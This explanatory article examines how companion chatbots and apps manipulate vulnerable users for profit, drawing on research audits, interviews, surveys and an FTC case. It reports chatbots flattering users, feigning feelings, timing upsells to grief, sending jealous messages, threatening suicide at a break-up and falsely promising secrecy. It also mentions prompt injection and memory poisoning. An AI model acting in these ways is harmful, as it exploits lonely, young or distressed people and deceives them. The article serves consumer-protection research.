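# Commercial manipulation of vulnerable users by chatbots

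## What counts as commercial manipulation by a chatbot?

Commercial manipulation by a chatbot means using a conversational program to earn money from people by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement instead of giving them reasons. The money may come from purchases or from other profitable behaviour, such as spending longer in front of advertisements or giving away personal details. Salespeople and website designers did this long before chatbots. Chatbots add conversation, and they can store what a user discloses, answer at any hour and, in many products, play the part of a friend or lover.

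One example comes from Replika, one of the oldest companion apps (apps whose main product is a simulated friendship or romance with a chatbot character). *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, describes a Replika character that sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user tried and failed to open them, the character wrote, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together." The case comes from a complaint that three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP), filed in January 2025 with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency of the United States. The groups also allege that the characters send upgrade messages during especially emotional or sexual parts of a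 conversation, according to *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025), an article in TIME. Replika did not answer Chow's requests for comment, and these remain its opponents' allegations. The word "together" presents the purchase as something a couple does, though only the user would pay, and the message gives no information about what the pro version does or costs.

### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

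Suppose a companion app offers voice calls with its character for $10 a month. A man whose wife recently died has been texting with the character for free for three weeks. The app could sell him the calls in four ways.

- **Persuasion:** "Voice calls cost $10 a month. You mentioned that typing hurts your hands, so they might suit you. Text chat stays free." The message gives a true and relevant reason, and he can refuse at no cost.
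- **Deception:** "Voice calls cost $10 a month, but the price doubles at midnight." The company plans no such rise. The man may reason perfectly well, but from a false belief that the seller has planted.
- **Coercion:** "Take voice calls for $10 a month, or on Friday I lose every memory of you." This can be entirely true, since the company is able to delete the stored conversations. It works by making refusal painful.
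- **Manipulation:** "Voice calls cost $10 a month. It's late, and you shouldn't have to be alone with this tonight." The message contains no lie and no threat. The offer arrives at the hour when grief has weakened his judgement, and its pull comes from the grief.

The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. The midnight message appealed to the man's loneliness, but that alone doesn't make it manipulative, because loneliness is a good reason to want company and a voice call supplies some. It also matters whether he would still want the calls the next morning, when he was rested and could see the price and the alternatives. If he would, the message did him little wrong, but if the sale depended on reaching him before then, the seller profited from his weakness. Nobody can test this on a single sale, so researchers tend to study designs or averages over many users.

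Messages often combine the four. A character that claims to lie awake missing the user, for example, is both deceptive and manipulative. Concealment is not part of the definition of manipulation, though it can make manipulation more effective. Michal Luria, one of the CDT researchers, told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that nearly all users realise they are talking to an AI, but that knowing this does not change how their brains respond. In the same programme, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School reported that people often notice and resist guilt and coercion, but are bad at spotting an appeal to their curiosity.

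### Dark patterns

Design researchers use a related term, "dark pattern", which originally meant a website design that tricks people into actions they might not otherwise take. Definitions have multiplied since. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines dark patterns broadly as software designs that covertly or overtly make people do things they would not otherwise do, some by deceiving them and others by manipulating them. Taken literally, this would include helpful recommendations, such as a good restaurant tip.

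Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer (2021) give a narrower definition, which Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) adopted for their audit of five companion apps, *Playing Games with My Heart*. Under this definition, a dark pattern is any interface that alters the user's choices, or the flow of information to the user, in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whether or not the designer intended it. An interface can do this without making a false statement. For example, a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" alters the choices, or at least how they look, and an app that reveals the price of a feature only after the user has tried to open it alters the flow of information.

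The definition's wording on intention matters a great deal for chatbots. Someone designs the buttons on an ordinary website, but a statistical model generates a chatbot's sentences, and Joshi and colleagues accept that a manipulative one may appear without anyone having planned it. They add that platforms differ in how often this happens, which points to design decisions, and that developers can tune a model to prolong conversations or steer users towards particular products. If the definition required intent, an operator could excuse almost any sentence as an accident. Whether a sentence comes "at the expense of the user's welfare" is still a matter of judgement. For instance, annotators working with Rauh and colleagues disagreed over whether a character's thanks after a purchase should count.

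### The CDT taxonomy

Joshi and colleagues wanted to know which of the dark patterns already described in other technologies could occur in chatbots. They collected patterns from the research literature, discarded those with no bearing on chatbots, worked out how each remaining one might look in a conversation, and searched for examples in real products. They ended with 37 patterns in five areas:

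- **Data and memory exploitation.** When the researchers asked Meta's chatbot to keep a secret, its reply was "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul", although companies can read such chats.
- **Misleading information.** Replika introduces its character as a companion that "truly cares".
- **Loss of autonomy for the sake of engagement.** Replika rewards users who log in on consecutive days.
- **False social and emotional connection.** A companion character may discuss a film it claims to have watched.
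- **Incentivised and coercive monetisation.** These are the patterns that concern spending directly.

The evidence for the monetisation patterns is uneven.

| Pattern | How it works | Evidence in chatbots, according to Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured selling | Repeated or urgent offers of a dearer version | Replika's persistent banner for its Pro version |
| Fake social proof | Presenting the happiest customers as typical | Replika's line that "millions" have met an AI soulmate, above smaller text giving 10 million users in all |
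| Underpowered free version, teasers | Making the free service worse, or cutting it off at an interesting point | ChatGPT's count of the messages left with its better model |
| Bait and switch | Promising one thing and delivering less | Replika's blurred selfies, from the complaint to the FTC |
| Sneaky purchases, disguised advertisements | Adding charges unasked, or hiding a commercial motive | Product suggestions on unclear grounds; no example of a secret charge |
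| Price comparison prevention | Bundling features so that nobody can compare offers | None; a theoretical possibility |
| Payment to avoid negative consequences | Charging users to keep what they already have | None yet |

The documented cases are mostly mild. An upgrade banner is ordinary marketing, and a message counter may simply be useful. The one truly coercive pattern, threatening to delete a companion unless the user pays, was still hypothetical when the researchers wrote in May 2026. They found that when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model that had powered an earlier version of ChatGPT, one user called the loss "a slow motion death of a 2-year bond", which suggests that such a threat would give a company a great deal of leverage.

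Another pattern, targeting users when they are vulnerable, is in the emotional area of the taxonomy but matters just as much for sales. Joshi and colleagues write that they have no evidence of companies using it. That seems slightly too generous, because the complaint from which they took the example of the blurred selfies also alleges upgrade offers at emotionally charged moments. This is not proof, but it does describe the tactic. The taxonomy lists what can happen, and the researchers did not measure how often any of it does. They also warn that the examples from their own test conversations may not recur.

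### How a chatbot earns money

Which patterns an operator has reason to use depends on where its income comes from.

An operator earns subscription revenue when a free user starts paying and in every month that the user does not cancel. Because the operator pays for the computing power each message uses, the most profitable subscriber may be one who keeps paying but writes little. The operator therefore profits when users become attached to the chatbot, forget to cancel or find cancelling difficult. Subscriptions also give the operator a motive to upsell, which means moving users from a free or cheap service to a more expensive one.

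In-app currency consists of coins, gems or similar tokens that users buy with real money and spend inside the app. Rauh and colleagues point out that tokens obscure how much money a person has spent and leave "loose change" in the account, which gives the person a reason to come back and buy more. Apps using this model profit from many small purchases. Free tokens for daily visits encourage these purchases by bringing people back to the shop. One app in the audit, Linky, gave out the daily reward on the same screen that advertised its subscription.

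With advertising, a third party pays to reach the user. The operator gains from long conversations, which leave room for more advertisements, and from knowing what a person wants or fears at a given moment. With commission, the merchant pays only when the user buys, so the operator has an incentive to secure sales and, where merchants pay different rates, to recommend the product with the highest commission over one that suits the user better.

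Data can be a source of income itself or can support the other sources. Conversations help operators train later models and build profiles of users, which gives operators a reason to have their chatbots ask questions. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a chatbot is asking for that reason. When the CDT researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, both chatbots asked for the room's dimensions and the user's budget, as a competent shop assistant would.

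None of these business models makes manipulation inevitable. A subscriber who feels cheated can leave, so subscription income depends at least partly on satisfied users. Advertising and commission income depends less on user satisfaction, because someone other than the user pays.

### Whose influence, and over whom

Bad influence can come from the operator, which chooses the chatbot's model, instructions and interface. The Replika complaint concerns an operator. Bad influence can also come from a paying third party, such as an advertiser, which may buy a sponsored recommendation, a product suggestion that the chatbot makes because someone pays for it. The user reads this suggestion in the same friendly voice as everything else. Joshi and colleagues note that even without a declared sponsor, users can rarely tell whether a suggestion is based on their stored preferences, search rankings, an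 affiliate deal or commercial incentives in the model's training.

Attackers, who have no agreement with anyone, may hide instructions in a web page or document that the chatbot reads (prompt injection) or plant false entries in what it stores about a user (memory poisoning). Either way, they exploit the trust that the operator has built. An operator can remedy its own manipulation by redesigning its product, and a clear label helps users discount a sponsor's suggestion, but attackers will not label anything, and only better security stops them.

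Some users are less able than others to resist commercial manipulation. Their vulnerability may come from a long-term trait or condition, such as young age, a cognitive disability or a chronic illness. It may also come from a temporary state, such as grief, loneliness or sudden debt, which can affect anyone. The complaint against Replika involves both kinds. In announcing it, TJLP (2025) named young people and neurodivergent users as especially at risk, and accused the company of advertising the app as a cure for loneliness and relationship difficulties.

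Legal definitions of vulnerability vary, but one practical difference is whether an app can screen for it at sign-up. An app can try to keep out everyone under 18, as Replika nominally does, although the director of the Young People's Alliance told Chow that many teenagers get past the barrier. A sign-up form cannot screen for a bereavement that happens a month later, but the user may tell the chatbot about it within minutes. A well-designed system can use that disclosure to hold back sales messages, while a badly designed one can use it to decide when to send them.

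### A precedent: Ashley Madison

Software that feigned affection to sell memberships predates language models. Ashley Madison is a dating site for people who want affairs. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), Americans had created about 19 million profiles on it since 2002, nearly 16 million of them male. The company's staff made up for some of the shortage of women by building "engager profiles" from the photographs and details of members who had been inactive for a year or more. In 2014 the site had 28,417 of these profiles, all but three of them female.

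The engager profiles sent winks, stock messages and automated replies to members who had no credits in their accounts. Anyone could receive these messages for free, but a man had to buy a full membership to reply. He could not tell an engager profile from a real woman's. The company also charged $19 to erase a profile completely, then kept some of the data for up to a year. That fee comes close to making users pay to avoid negative consequences, a practice the CDT researchers have not yet found in a chatbot.

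Criminals can also exploit intimate data that an operator gathers for its own profit. In 2015, hackers published details of more than 36 million Ashley Madison accounts, including those of people who had paid to have their data erased, and the FTC warned of extortion and fraud.

In December 2016 the FTC (2016) announced a settlement with Ashley Madison's operators, which also covered their lax security and false promises of deletion. The court order set a judgment of $8.75 million but suspended most of it. The companies paid about $1.6 million, half to the FTC and half to 13 states and the District of Columbia. That was about 3.5 per cent of the site's estimated 2015 revenue in the United States, $47.4 million. Fortune (2016) reported that the parent company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and that another operator, JDI Dating, had paid $616,165 in 2014 over similar practices.

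The case against the fake profiles rested on the company's deception of men into believing that real women were writing to them. That reasoning applies only partly to companion apps, because nearly all their users know they are talking to software and pay anyway. A regulator who objects to such a sale has to identify a different false belief, perhaps one created by a character's claim to feel lonely, or show that the sale was unfair even without a false belief.

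## Why do people become attached to chatbots, and who is most exposed?

A person can know that a chatbot is software and still grow attached to it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes a 22-year-old man in a romance with ChatGPT. He sent it photographs of the terrible meals at his workplace, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said that he and the chatbot both knew it was virtual, but "I still feel that she exists".

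Psychologists originally developed attachment theory to describe the bond between infants and their caregivers. Julian De Freitas applies it to companion apps in a working paper of May 2026, which the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises. People attached to someone try to stay close, suffer when separated, go to that person for comfort, and draw enough security from the bond to get on with the rest of their lives. De Freitas finds signs of all four among companion users. In a study of 14 Replika users, for instance, people made the chatbot part of their lunch breaks and bedtimes. In another study, Replika users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked theirs below their human relationships. The gap may come from Replika's design, but people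 who want closeness are also more likely to download Replika.

### How the bond forms

Chen and Hiniker, of the University of Washington, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with a chatbot when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. The researchers grouped the chatbots' behaviour under three themes: manufacturing intimacy, fostering co-dependency and violating the user's boundaries. Their examples show how the bond grows and what a seller could gain as it does.

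**Human-like cues** make a chatbot seem like a person, which wins customers and helps to bring them back. One man chose the companion app Nomi over Replika because its pictures looked like photographs of a normal person. Another wanted to leave an app called Kindroid but went back because its characters waved and moved their mouths as they talked. Words alone can have a similar effect. A woman who felt lonely while travelling sent her companion a photo of the place, and it recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant, saying it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the trip was invented, but she felt less lonely, and she later found the restaurant. Nothing in her account suggests that anyone paid for the recommendation, but an advertiser would be interested in a companion that can send customers to a business.

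**Constant availability** makes using a chatbot a habit. A companion chatbot answers at once and at any hour, whereas human friends sleep, work and lose patience. When a young woman asked Replika whether she would die alone with her cats, it told her that she would meet many people and added, "you have me". She said this made it seem more like a person and less like a tool. Many characters also ended almost every reply with a question, so conversations had no natural stopping point. The extra time is worth most to operators that sell advertising, while those that charge a flat monthly fee gain only if the habit keeps users subscribed.

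**Validation** builds trust. When one woman told her companion that she gave up easily, it answered that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and to ask for its judgement more often. Some users notice the flattery. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), more than a third of American adults who use chatbots for social or emotional purposes said that theirs agreed with them too much. This trust is commercially valuable because it may carry over from personal advice to advice about what to buy.

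Validation can also make a chatbot seem worth paying for. A 20-year-old autistic man told Chen and Hiniker that when he complained about his family, his companion would reply that its own family had disliked its autism too. He said the conversations helped his mental health and that "the $40 is worth it". The researchers do not say what period the $40 covered. The companion's family was fictional, but the conversations may well have helped him, and that is a sensible reason to pay. His case is hard to classify as manipulation unless the invented biography persuaded him to pay.

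When a chatbot brings up something private that a user mentioned days earlier, the user feels cared for and discloses more, which gives the chatbot more to bring up later. Replika starts collecting personal details before the first conversation, with a long sign-up survey that Rauh and colleagues found covers users' desires and mental health. These details could help an operator decide what to offer and when. They also make it harder to switch, since a rival's character would know nothing about the user. Character.AI, where people chat with characters created by other users, warned users on its account-deletion screen that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared", according to Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*.

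**A character that seems to need care** adds a sense of duty. De Freitas considers this importantly different from ordinary comfort, because the user gives care as well as receiving it. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she swore that she did. When another user complained that he was tired of studying, his companion wondered aloud whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this kind of anxiety in a companion and a tendency to make users feel protective can both cause harm, but it did not measure either effect. People who would readily cancel a service may hesitate to abandon a character that seems to depend on them, and some characters make similar appeals when a user says goodbye.

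Caring about a chatbot can lead directly to spending money on it. One woman's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her, and she then had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she had to pay for more.

### When the bond turns coercive

The third theme in the interviews was violated boundaries, where companions behaved in ways users did not want. One companion turned every topic towards sex and, when its user objected, replied that sexuality was part of its nature. Another sent a woman jealous notifications while she was visiting her real boyfriend, asking why she was not with it.

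In the most extreme case, a 21-year-old woman's Character.AI companion insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She said this scared her even though she knew it was not a real person, and that she was now afraid to try another such relationship. Another user had based the character on a figure in a novel who had a mental illness, so the threat may have been faithful role-play rather than a way to keep customers. The incident is therefore weak evidence that anyone planned the threat for profit, though the company is still responsible for what its product sends to users.

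Chen and Hiniker conclude that companion chatbots are "designed to hold onto users tightly". Their evidence that the chatbots cling to users is stronger than their evidence that this is by design. Five of the 16 people had formed their romance with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, none of which is mainly a companion product. In those cases, the clinging language could have come from the user's own role-play or from a model's general tendency to please.

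Interviews with sixteen recruited people also cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers advertised on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and contacted people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so casual users were less likely to take part. Participants chose which excerpts to share, and stigma may have affected both who came forward and what they disclosed. The interviews do show that these messages occur in products people use and how it feels to receive them, but without a comparison group they cannot establish that a particular message made anyone stay longer or spend more.

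### Three forms of compulsive use

Shen and colleagues used a larger but still selective sample. They collected 794 Reddit posts and comments about chatbot addiction, written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025, and analysed the 334 they judged relevant. They describe three types of addiction and trace the compulsion to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want, on any subject, with almost no effort.

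- **Escapist Roleplay (125 cases).** The user becomes immersed in invented worlds, often with several characters, and comes to prefer them to ordinary life.
- **Pseudosocial Companion (86 cases).** The user treats a chatbot as a friend, partner or relative and puts it ahead of people.
- **Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13 cases).** The user keeps asking questions in search of information, at the expense of work or health.

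The distinction matters commercially because attachment to a single character is only one source of compulsion, and not the largest in these posts. A role-player might pay for more characters or more freedom to customise them, while someone in love with a single companion might pay to keep it or to hear its voice. A person in a rabbit hole may feel no affection, but their long sessions would still give an advertiser many opportunities. These are inferences, because Shen and colleagues did not count spending among the symptoms.

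Among the 197 entries that described symptoms, 109 reported that chatbots dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour, 63 reported conflict with other parts of life, and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. The word "addiction" remains contested; Shen and colleagues cite critics who argue that there is too little evidence that people's lives are impaired, and offer the posts as a reply. The posts show that some people feel unable to stop and say that their schoolwork or relationships suffer. However, they are self-diagnoses found by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they cannot show how common the problem is among chatbot users. The proportions of the three types may also reflect who likes to write on Reddit.

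### Which users are most exposed?

Emotional use of chatbots is now common. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27 per cent of American adults online have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It then surveyed 1,000 of these users in May 2026, and 31 per cent considered their chatbot a friend. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reported that in 2025, 42.8 per cent of about 1,058 people across 70 countries used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so they do not establish a trend. Both suggest that many people have some attachment that a seller could use, but it is harder to find out who is least able to resist.

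Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's media, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of the 9-year-olds, although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). These figures include use for homework help, so they do not show how many children have a simulated friend. Most children say they use chatbots both for homework and when they are stressed, lonely or anxious, according to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

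An earlier Common Sense survey, which Rauh and colleagues cite, asked 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 specifically about AI companions. It found that 72 per cent had tried one, 52 per cent used them regularly and 33 per cent used them for friendship, romance, emotional support or other social purposes. These figures measure exposure to the product, not how often chatbots pressed children to buy something or whether children yield more readily than adults. It is reasonable to worry that children yield more readily, but that claim needs separate evidence.

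Young people who have used AI as a companion report more loneliness than those who have not, according to a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Of those surveyed, 33 per cent had used AI this way. The researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to chatbots, whether chatbots affect their social lives, or whether something else explains both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

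Most companion users have at least one strong in-person friendship, however. About 33 per cent of Gallup's respondents used a companion, and only about 7 per cent had no such friendship. Even if everyone in that 7 per cent used a companion, they would make up about a fifth of users.

Loneliness may also be a poor guide to who becomes dependent. Kashyap Rajesh, a Cornell student who consulted on a study of young people, said that loneliness and number of friends barely predicted dependent use. Better predictors were feeling like a burden to others, feeling unable to be oneself and having no one to turn to, he told KEYT, a California television station, in August 2026. This is compatible with Gallup's result. Loneliness could lead many people to try a companion chatbot, and fear of burdening others could determine who comes to rely on it, because a chatbot never seems to tire of listening.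 The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) also judges that the risk is concentrated in heavy users, who are often vulnerable and isolated.

**People with mental illness.** Several studies that Shen and colleagues review associate depression and anxiety with dependence on chatbots, and low self-esteem with problematic use. In their own data, 22 entries in the role-play group mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. These findings concern dependence, not spending, and again the causation could run either way. The commercial concern is that an operator can learn of the condition from the user's own messages. General-purpose chatbots raise the same concern. *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (Barbier and Marchandon, 2026) reports a warning from the researcher Franke Föyen that these chatbots are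 designed for engagement and that their makers' goals may conflict with the needs of mental healthcare.

The studies of young users offer little evidence about older adults. Gallup's respondents were at most 22, and the oldest person Chen and Hiniker interviewed was 26. Bereavement, illness and living alone could all make a constantly available companion more valuable to an older person and a sales message harder to refuse. But this concern is inferred from older people's circumstances rather than measured, and it could be wrong. An 80-year-old may have more savings to lose, but may also have more experience of salesmen or find a chatbot less convincing.

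Rauh and colleagues found slot-machine games in the chatbot app Linky, which also sets its users new tasks each day. Such features are an obvious danger to people who struggle to control their spending or gambling, but an audit of the interface cannot show who plays the games or how much they lose. To measure that, researchers would need payment records linked to information about the users, including the small number who may account for much of an app's income.

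### How a companion can help and exploit the same person

De Freitas and colleagues reported in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in 2026 that AI companions reduce loneliness. In the survey described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*, 59 per cent of respondents said that AI gave them needed support, but the same share would rather talk to friends or family. A randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that, for some groups, involvement with a companion took time and energy away from other people. An evening with a chatbot could therefore make someone feel better but leave less time for friendships that would help over the following year.

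Even if the benefit had no such drawback, an operator could still exploit users. The comfort a companion gives is most of what its operator can charge for or threaten to take away. The more a user depends on the conversations, the more they may be willing to pay and the harder it becomes to leave. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) treats the relief of loneliness and the sale of intimacy as parts of the same business.

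Averages can also hide harm to a few users. Suppose 100 people use a companion chatbot for a month. Ninety-five feel a little less lonely and spend $10 each, while the other five feel much less lonely but spend money they need for rent. A trial that measured only loneliness would make the product look like a complete success, because all 100 people felt less lonely.

De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment, in which reliable support helps a person, from dysfunctional attachment, which can cause anxiety. Dysfunctional attachment may arise when the companion responds inconsistently, for example after an abrupt update. Operators control much of that consistency, since they can change a character overnight or interrupt a conversation at a painful moment because the user's free messages have run out.

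Companion chatbots can provide most of the same comfort without pressuring users. Chen and Hiniker recommend that they let users end the relationship, match the user's level of intimacy, and stop ending every turn with a question. A chatbot can remember a bad day or answer kindly at midnight without the begging and jealousy that their participants described. One participant told her Replika that she wanted to go out and talk to people, and it encouraged her to go, though it added that until then she would always have it.

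## How do companion apps turn attachment into subscriptions and purchases?

Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025. The popular ones let people start chatting for free, so operators need a way to get users to pay, and a user's growing fondness for the character gives them many opportunities to do so.

An audit by researchers, most of them at Trinity College Dublin, shows in detail how five companion apps turn attachment into subscriptions and purchases. The researchers listed more than 130 companion apps, kept those that focus on simulating relationships and let users customise the characters, and picked the five with the most users: Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky. One researcher then played a new user of each app, following a script and recording the screen.

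In the first round, the researcher opened an account and made a character. In the second, still without paying, the researcher sent a few messages, tried the memory, voice and image features, and clicked through every setting, shop and mini-game. In the third, the researcher made a small purchase of in-app currency, then subscribed, explored everything behind the paywall, and went through the steps for cancelling. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it would send.

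The whole team annotated the first round to learn the method. For the other two rounds, two researchers separately reviewed each app's recordings, marked every dark pattern they saw, and then met to compare notes.

### From sign-up to payment

New users often do some work before they see a price. Nomi and Paradot guide them through creating a character, and Replika adds its long survey. HiWaifu and Linky skip this step and open with a catalogue of ready-made characters, some of them sexualised. In all five apps, characters commonly expressed vulnerability and longing from the start of the conversation. Chow mentions a 2023 study in which Replika's characters gave presents and brought up confessing love, and users became attached in as little as two weeks. Users who see a price after this already have a reason to pay it.

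Companion apps often reveal the price late. HiWaifu and Nomi displayed subscription-only features as if they were available, and showed the charge only when the user tried one. HiWaifu also listed features as free, but the fine print set a limit after which the user had to pay. Rauh and colleagues found some version of this delay in all five apps. The delay probably works because users see the price only after they have chosen something they want, such as a particular picture. An honest free trial also postpones payment, but it shows the price at the start.

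Paradot similarly told the user that it was creating memories, but showed a pitch to upgrade when the user clicked to see them. It was asking the user to pay to see what it had kept from their own conversations. Someone fond of the character would also be curious about what the character had "remembered".

Linky, Paradot and Replika measure the user's relationship with the character in levels. Users earn points for certain actions, and as they level up they unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. In Replika they also receive currency. According to its help page *Gems & Coins*, a user who reaches level 3 receives 20 coins, and a subscriber also receives gems, a second currency. Video games have used levels for decades, and the annotators disagreed about whether locking features behind them is a dark pattern. But unlike game levels, which usually reflect progress through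 the game, levels in companion apps make heavier use look like a closer friendship.

The same three apps give users a little currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky hands out this reward on its subscription screen, so users see the subscription offer every time they collect it. Replika adds a special item on the seventh consecutive day and then restarts the count. Linky and Paradot also give currency to users who switch on notifications. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to turn them off.

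Linky also sells random draws through "gacha" games, named after Japanese capsule-toy machines. Users spend in-app currency to draw cards, some rarer than others. Suppose, with invented odds, that each draw costs the equivalent of $1 and one in 50 produces the card a player wants. Getting the card would cost $50 on average, but about 36 per cent of players still wouldn't have it after 50 draws, and about 13 per cent wouldn't have it after 100. If the card were sold for a fixed $50, players could decide whether it was worth the price before spending anything.

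Replika's avatar stands in the background of the subscription screens and expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. Many games sell clothes for a character, and the buyer knows they are decoration, but when the character appears delighted, the purchase becomes a gift to someone the user cares about, and declining to buy starts to feel ungenerous. According to Replika's *How do I buy things?*, users can also buy the character personality traits and interests. Paradot's shop charged more for white skin tones than for any others.

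The apps often did not make clear what subscribers would get for their money. Paradot promised a character that was "smarter, more emotionally aware", which users cannot check before paying or easily check afterwards. Some apps did not say how many images each subscription tier included. Image generation is often a paid feature, but the images the apps generated during the audit looked worse than those in their advertising. Four of the apps, all except Nomi, were also unclear about how to unsubscribe.

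Operators can also make money from users who never subscribe. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video advertisement every time a user opened a chat. Paradot and HiWaifu gave currency to users who invited friends. Paradot also carried an advertisement for a scheme that paid people to post convincing testimonials about the app on social media. The advertisement appeared to come from a third party, and Rauh and colleagues could not tell how involved Paradot's operator was.

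### How in-app currency hides a price

All five apps use an in-app currency. The figures in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any app that sells its currency in fixed bundles.

Suppose an app sells gems only in bundles of 800 for $10. A woman wants to buy her companion a winter coat, which costs 500 gems. At the bundle rate, 500 gems convert to $6.25, but she has to pay $10 and is left with 300 gems. If the app sells nothing she wants for 300 gems or less, the coat has cost her $10, 60 per cent more than the converted price.

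The leftover gems also affect what she does next. She is 200 gems short of a second coat. If she buys another bundle, she will have 1,100 gems, enough for two more coats, and will have paid $20 for three, or about $6.67 each. Paying $10 for one coat now looks like the worst deal, although it was the least she could spend to get a coat. If she waits instead, and the app gives her 20 free gems a day, she will have enough for the second coat after ten days of logging in, which gives the operator ten more visits instead of a second payment.

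Replika's shop uses two currencies, coins and gems. Coins buy most items, but some rare ones require gems, according to Replika's *What are Coins & Gems?*. Users can buy gems with money and convert gems into coins, so working out the dollar price of a sofa priced in coins takes two conversions. Coins earned by chatting go into the same balance as coins converted from purchased gems, so users can't tell from their balance how much they have spent.

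The shop shows the price in coins or gems before the user confirms a purchase, but it doesn't show the price in money. An operator could fix most of this problem by listing the dollar price beside every item and letting people buy the exact number of coins or gems they need.

### What the audit counted

The annotators sorted the dark patterns into three groups. Information-flow patterns omit, delay, obscure or falsify information the user needs. Choice-architecture patterns restrict the user's options or present them unequally. The remaining patterns, which include pop-up advertisements, fitted neither description.

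| App | Distinctive features | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | A single character, animated in a room the user can furnish | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
| Linky | Daily tasks, slot machines, random-draw cards | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | Anime characters, role-play, video advertisements | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | Characters with jobs and home cities, a "dating space" | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
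| Nomi | One-to-one relationship; no shop, games or levels | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

A regulator who looked only for lies would miss most of what the annotators found. Only 7 of the 87 information-flow patterns were false statements, five in Replika and two in Nomi, while 54 involved missing or unclear information. Among the choice-architecture patterns, 53 were unequal presentation, and about two-thirds of those involved buttons.

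The totals are too close to support a ranking. A small "X" beside a large "subscribe" button counts as one pattern, and a slot machine might also count as only one. Apps with more screens give annotators more places to find patterns, and since each app had its own pair of annotators, some of the difference may come from how each pair counted. Nomi has no shop, games or levels, yet its annotators recorded 50 patterns, so an app can put considerable pressure on its users with little more than buttons and vague descriptions.

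The apps differ more clearly in how they keep people interested. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of anthropomorphic design, which presents a chatbot as having feelings, needs, a body or a life of its own. Paradot had 58 and Replika 51, while none of the other three had more than 25. Replika's character keeps a "diary" of what it supposedly did while the user was away, and some entries seem to invite the user to disclose more. Linky had the fewest instances, 18, but accounted for 24 of the 32 annotations of erotic or objectifying content. The researcher had registered as a man who wanted to chat with women, which may explain some of this content, although it began to appear before the app asked about these preferences. Linky seems to rely more on sex, games and a constant supply of new messages than on the illusion of one devoted partner.

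The pairs of annotators could not agree on 4 of the information-flow cases, 8 of the choice-architecture cases and 11 of the others. Most of these disputes were about degree, such as when an ordinary advertisement or a reward for inviting a friend becomes manipulative. The low numbers are only partly reassuring, because they count only the disagreements that remained after discussion. The team used two annotators per app to broaden coverage and did not aim for full agreement, so the figures do not show how often both annotators independently noticed the same pattern.

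As a check, the team collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps from April 2025 to April 2026. For each app and each kind of problem, they read the 20 reviews whose wording was closest to a description of the problem and judged whether each really described it. On average, about 6 of the 20 did so for either kind of dark pattern, compared with nearly 14 for crashes and poor performance. One Replika reviewer objected to the cost of a subscription when "you don't even get to see what's available". Because the researchers selected the closest matches, these results don't measure how common the complaints are, but they do show that some paying customers noticed the same problems as the annotators. Others may not have recognised the dark patterns, and some reviewers praised the human-like design.

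The audit covers only what a new user saw in November 2025, not what happens after months of conversation, when attachment is likely to be stronger and sales messages more effective. The apps also change quickly. Replika says on its undated *Press & Research* page that it has rebuilt its app "from the ground up", so some of the screens in the audit may no longer exist.

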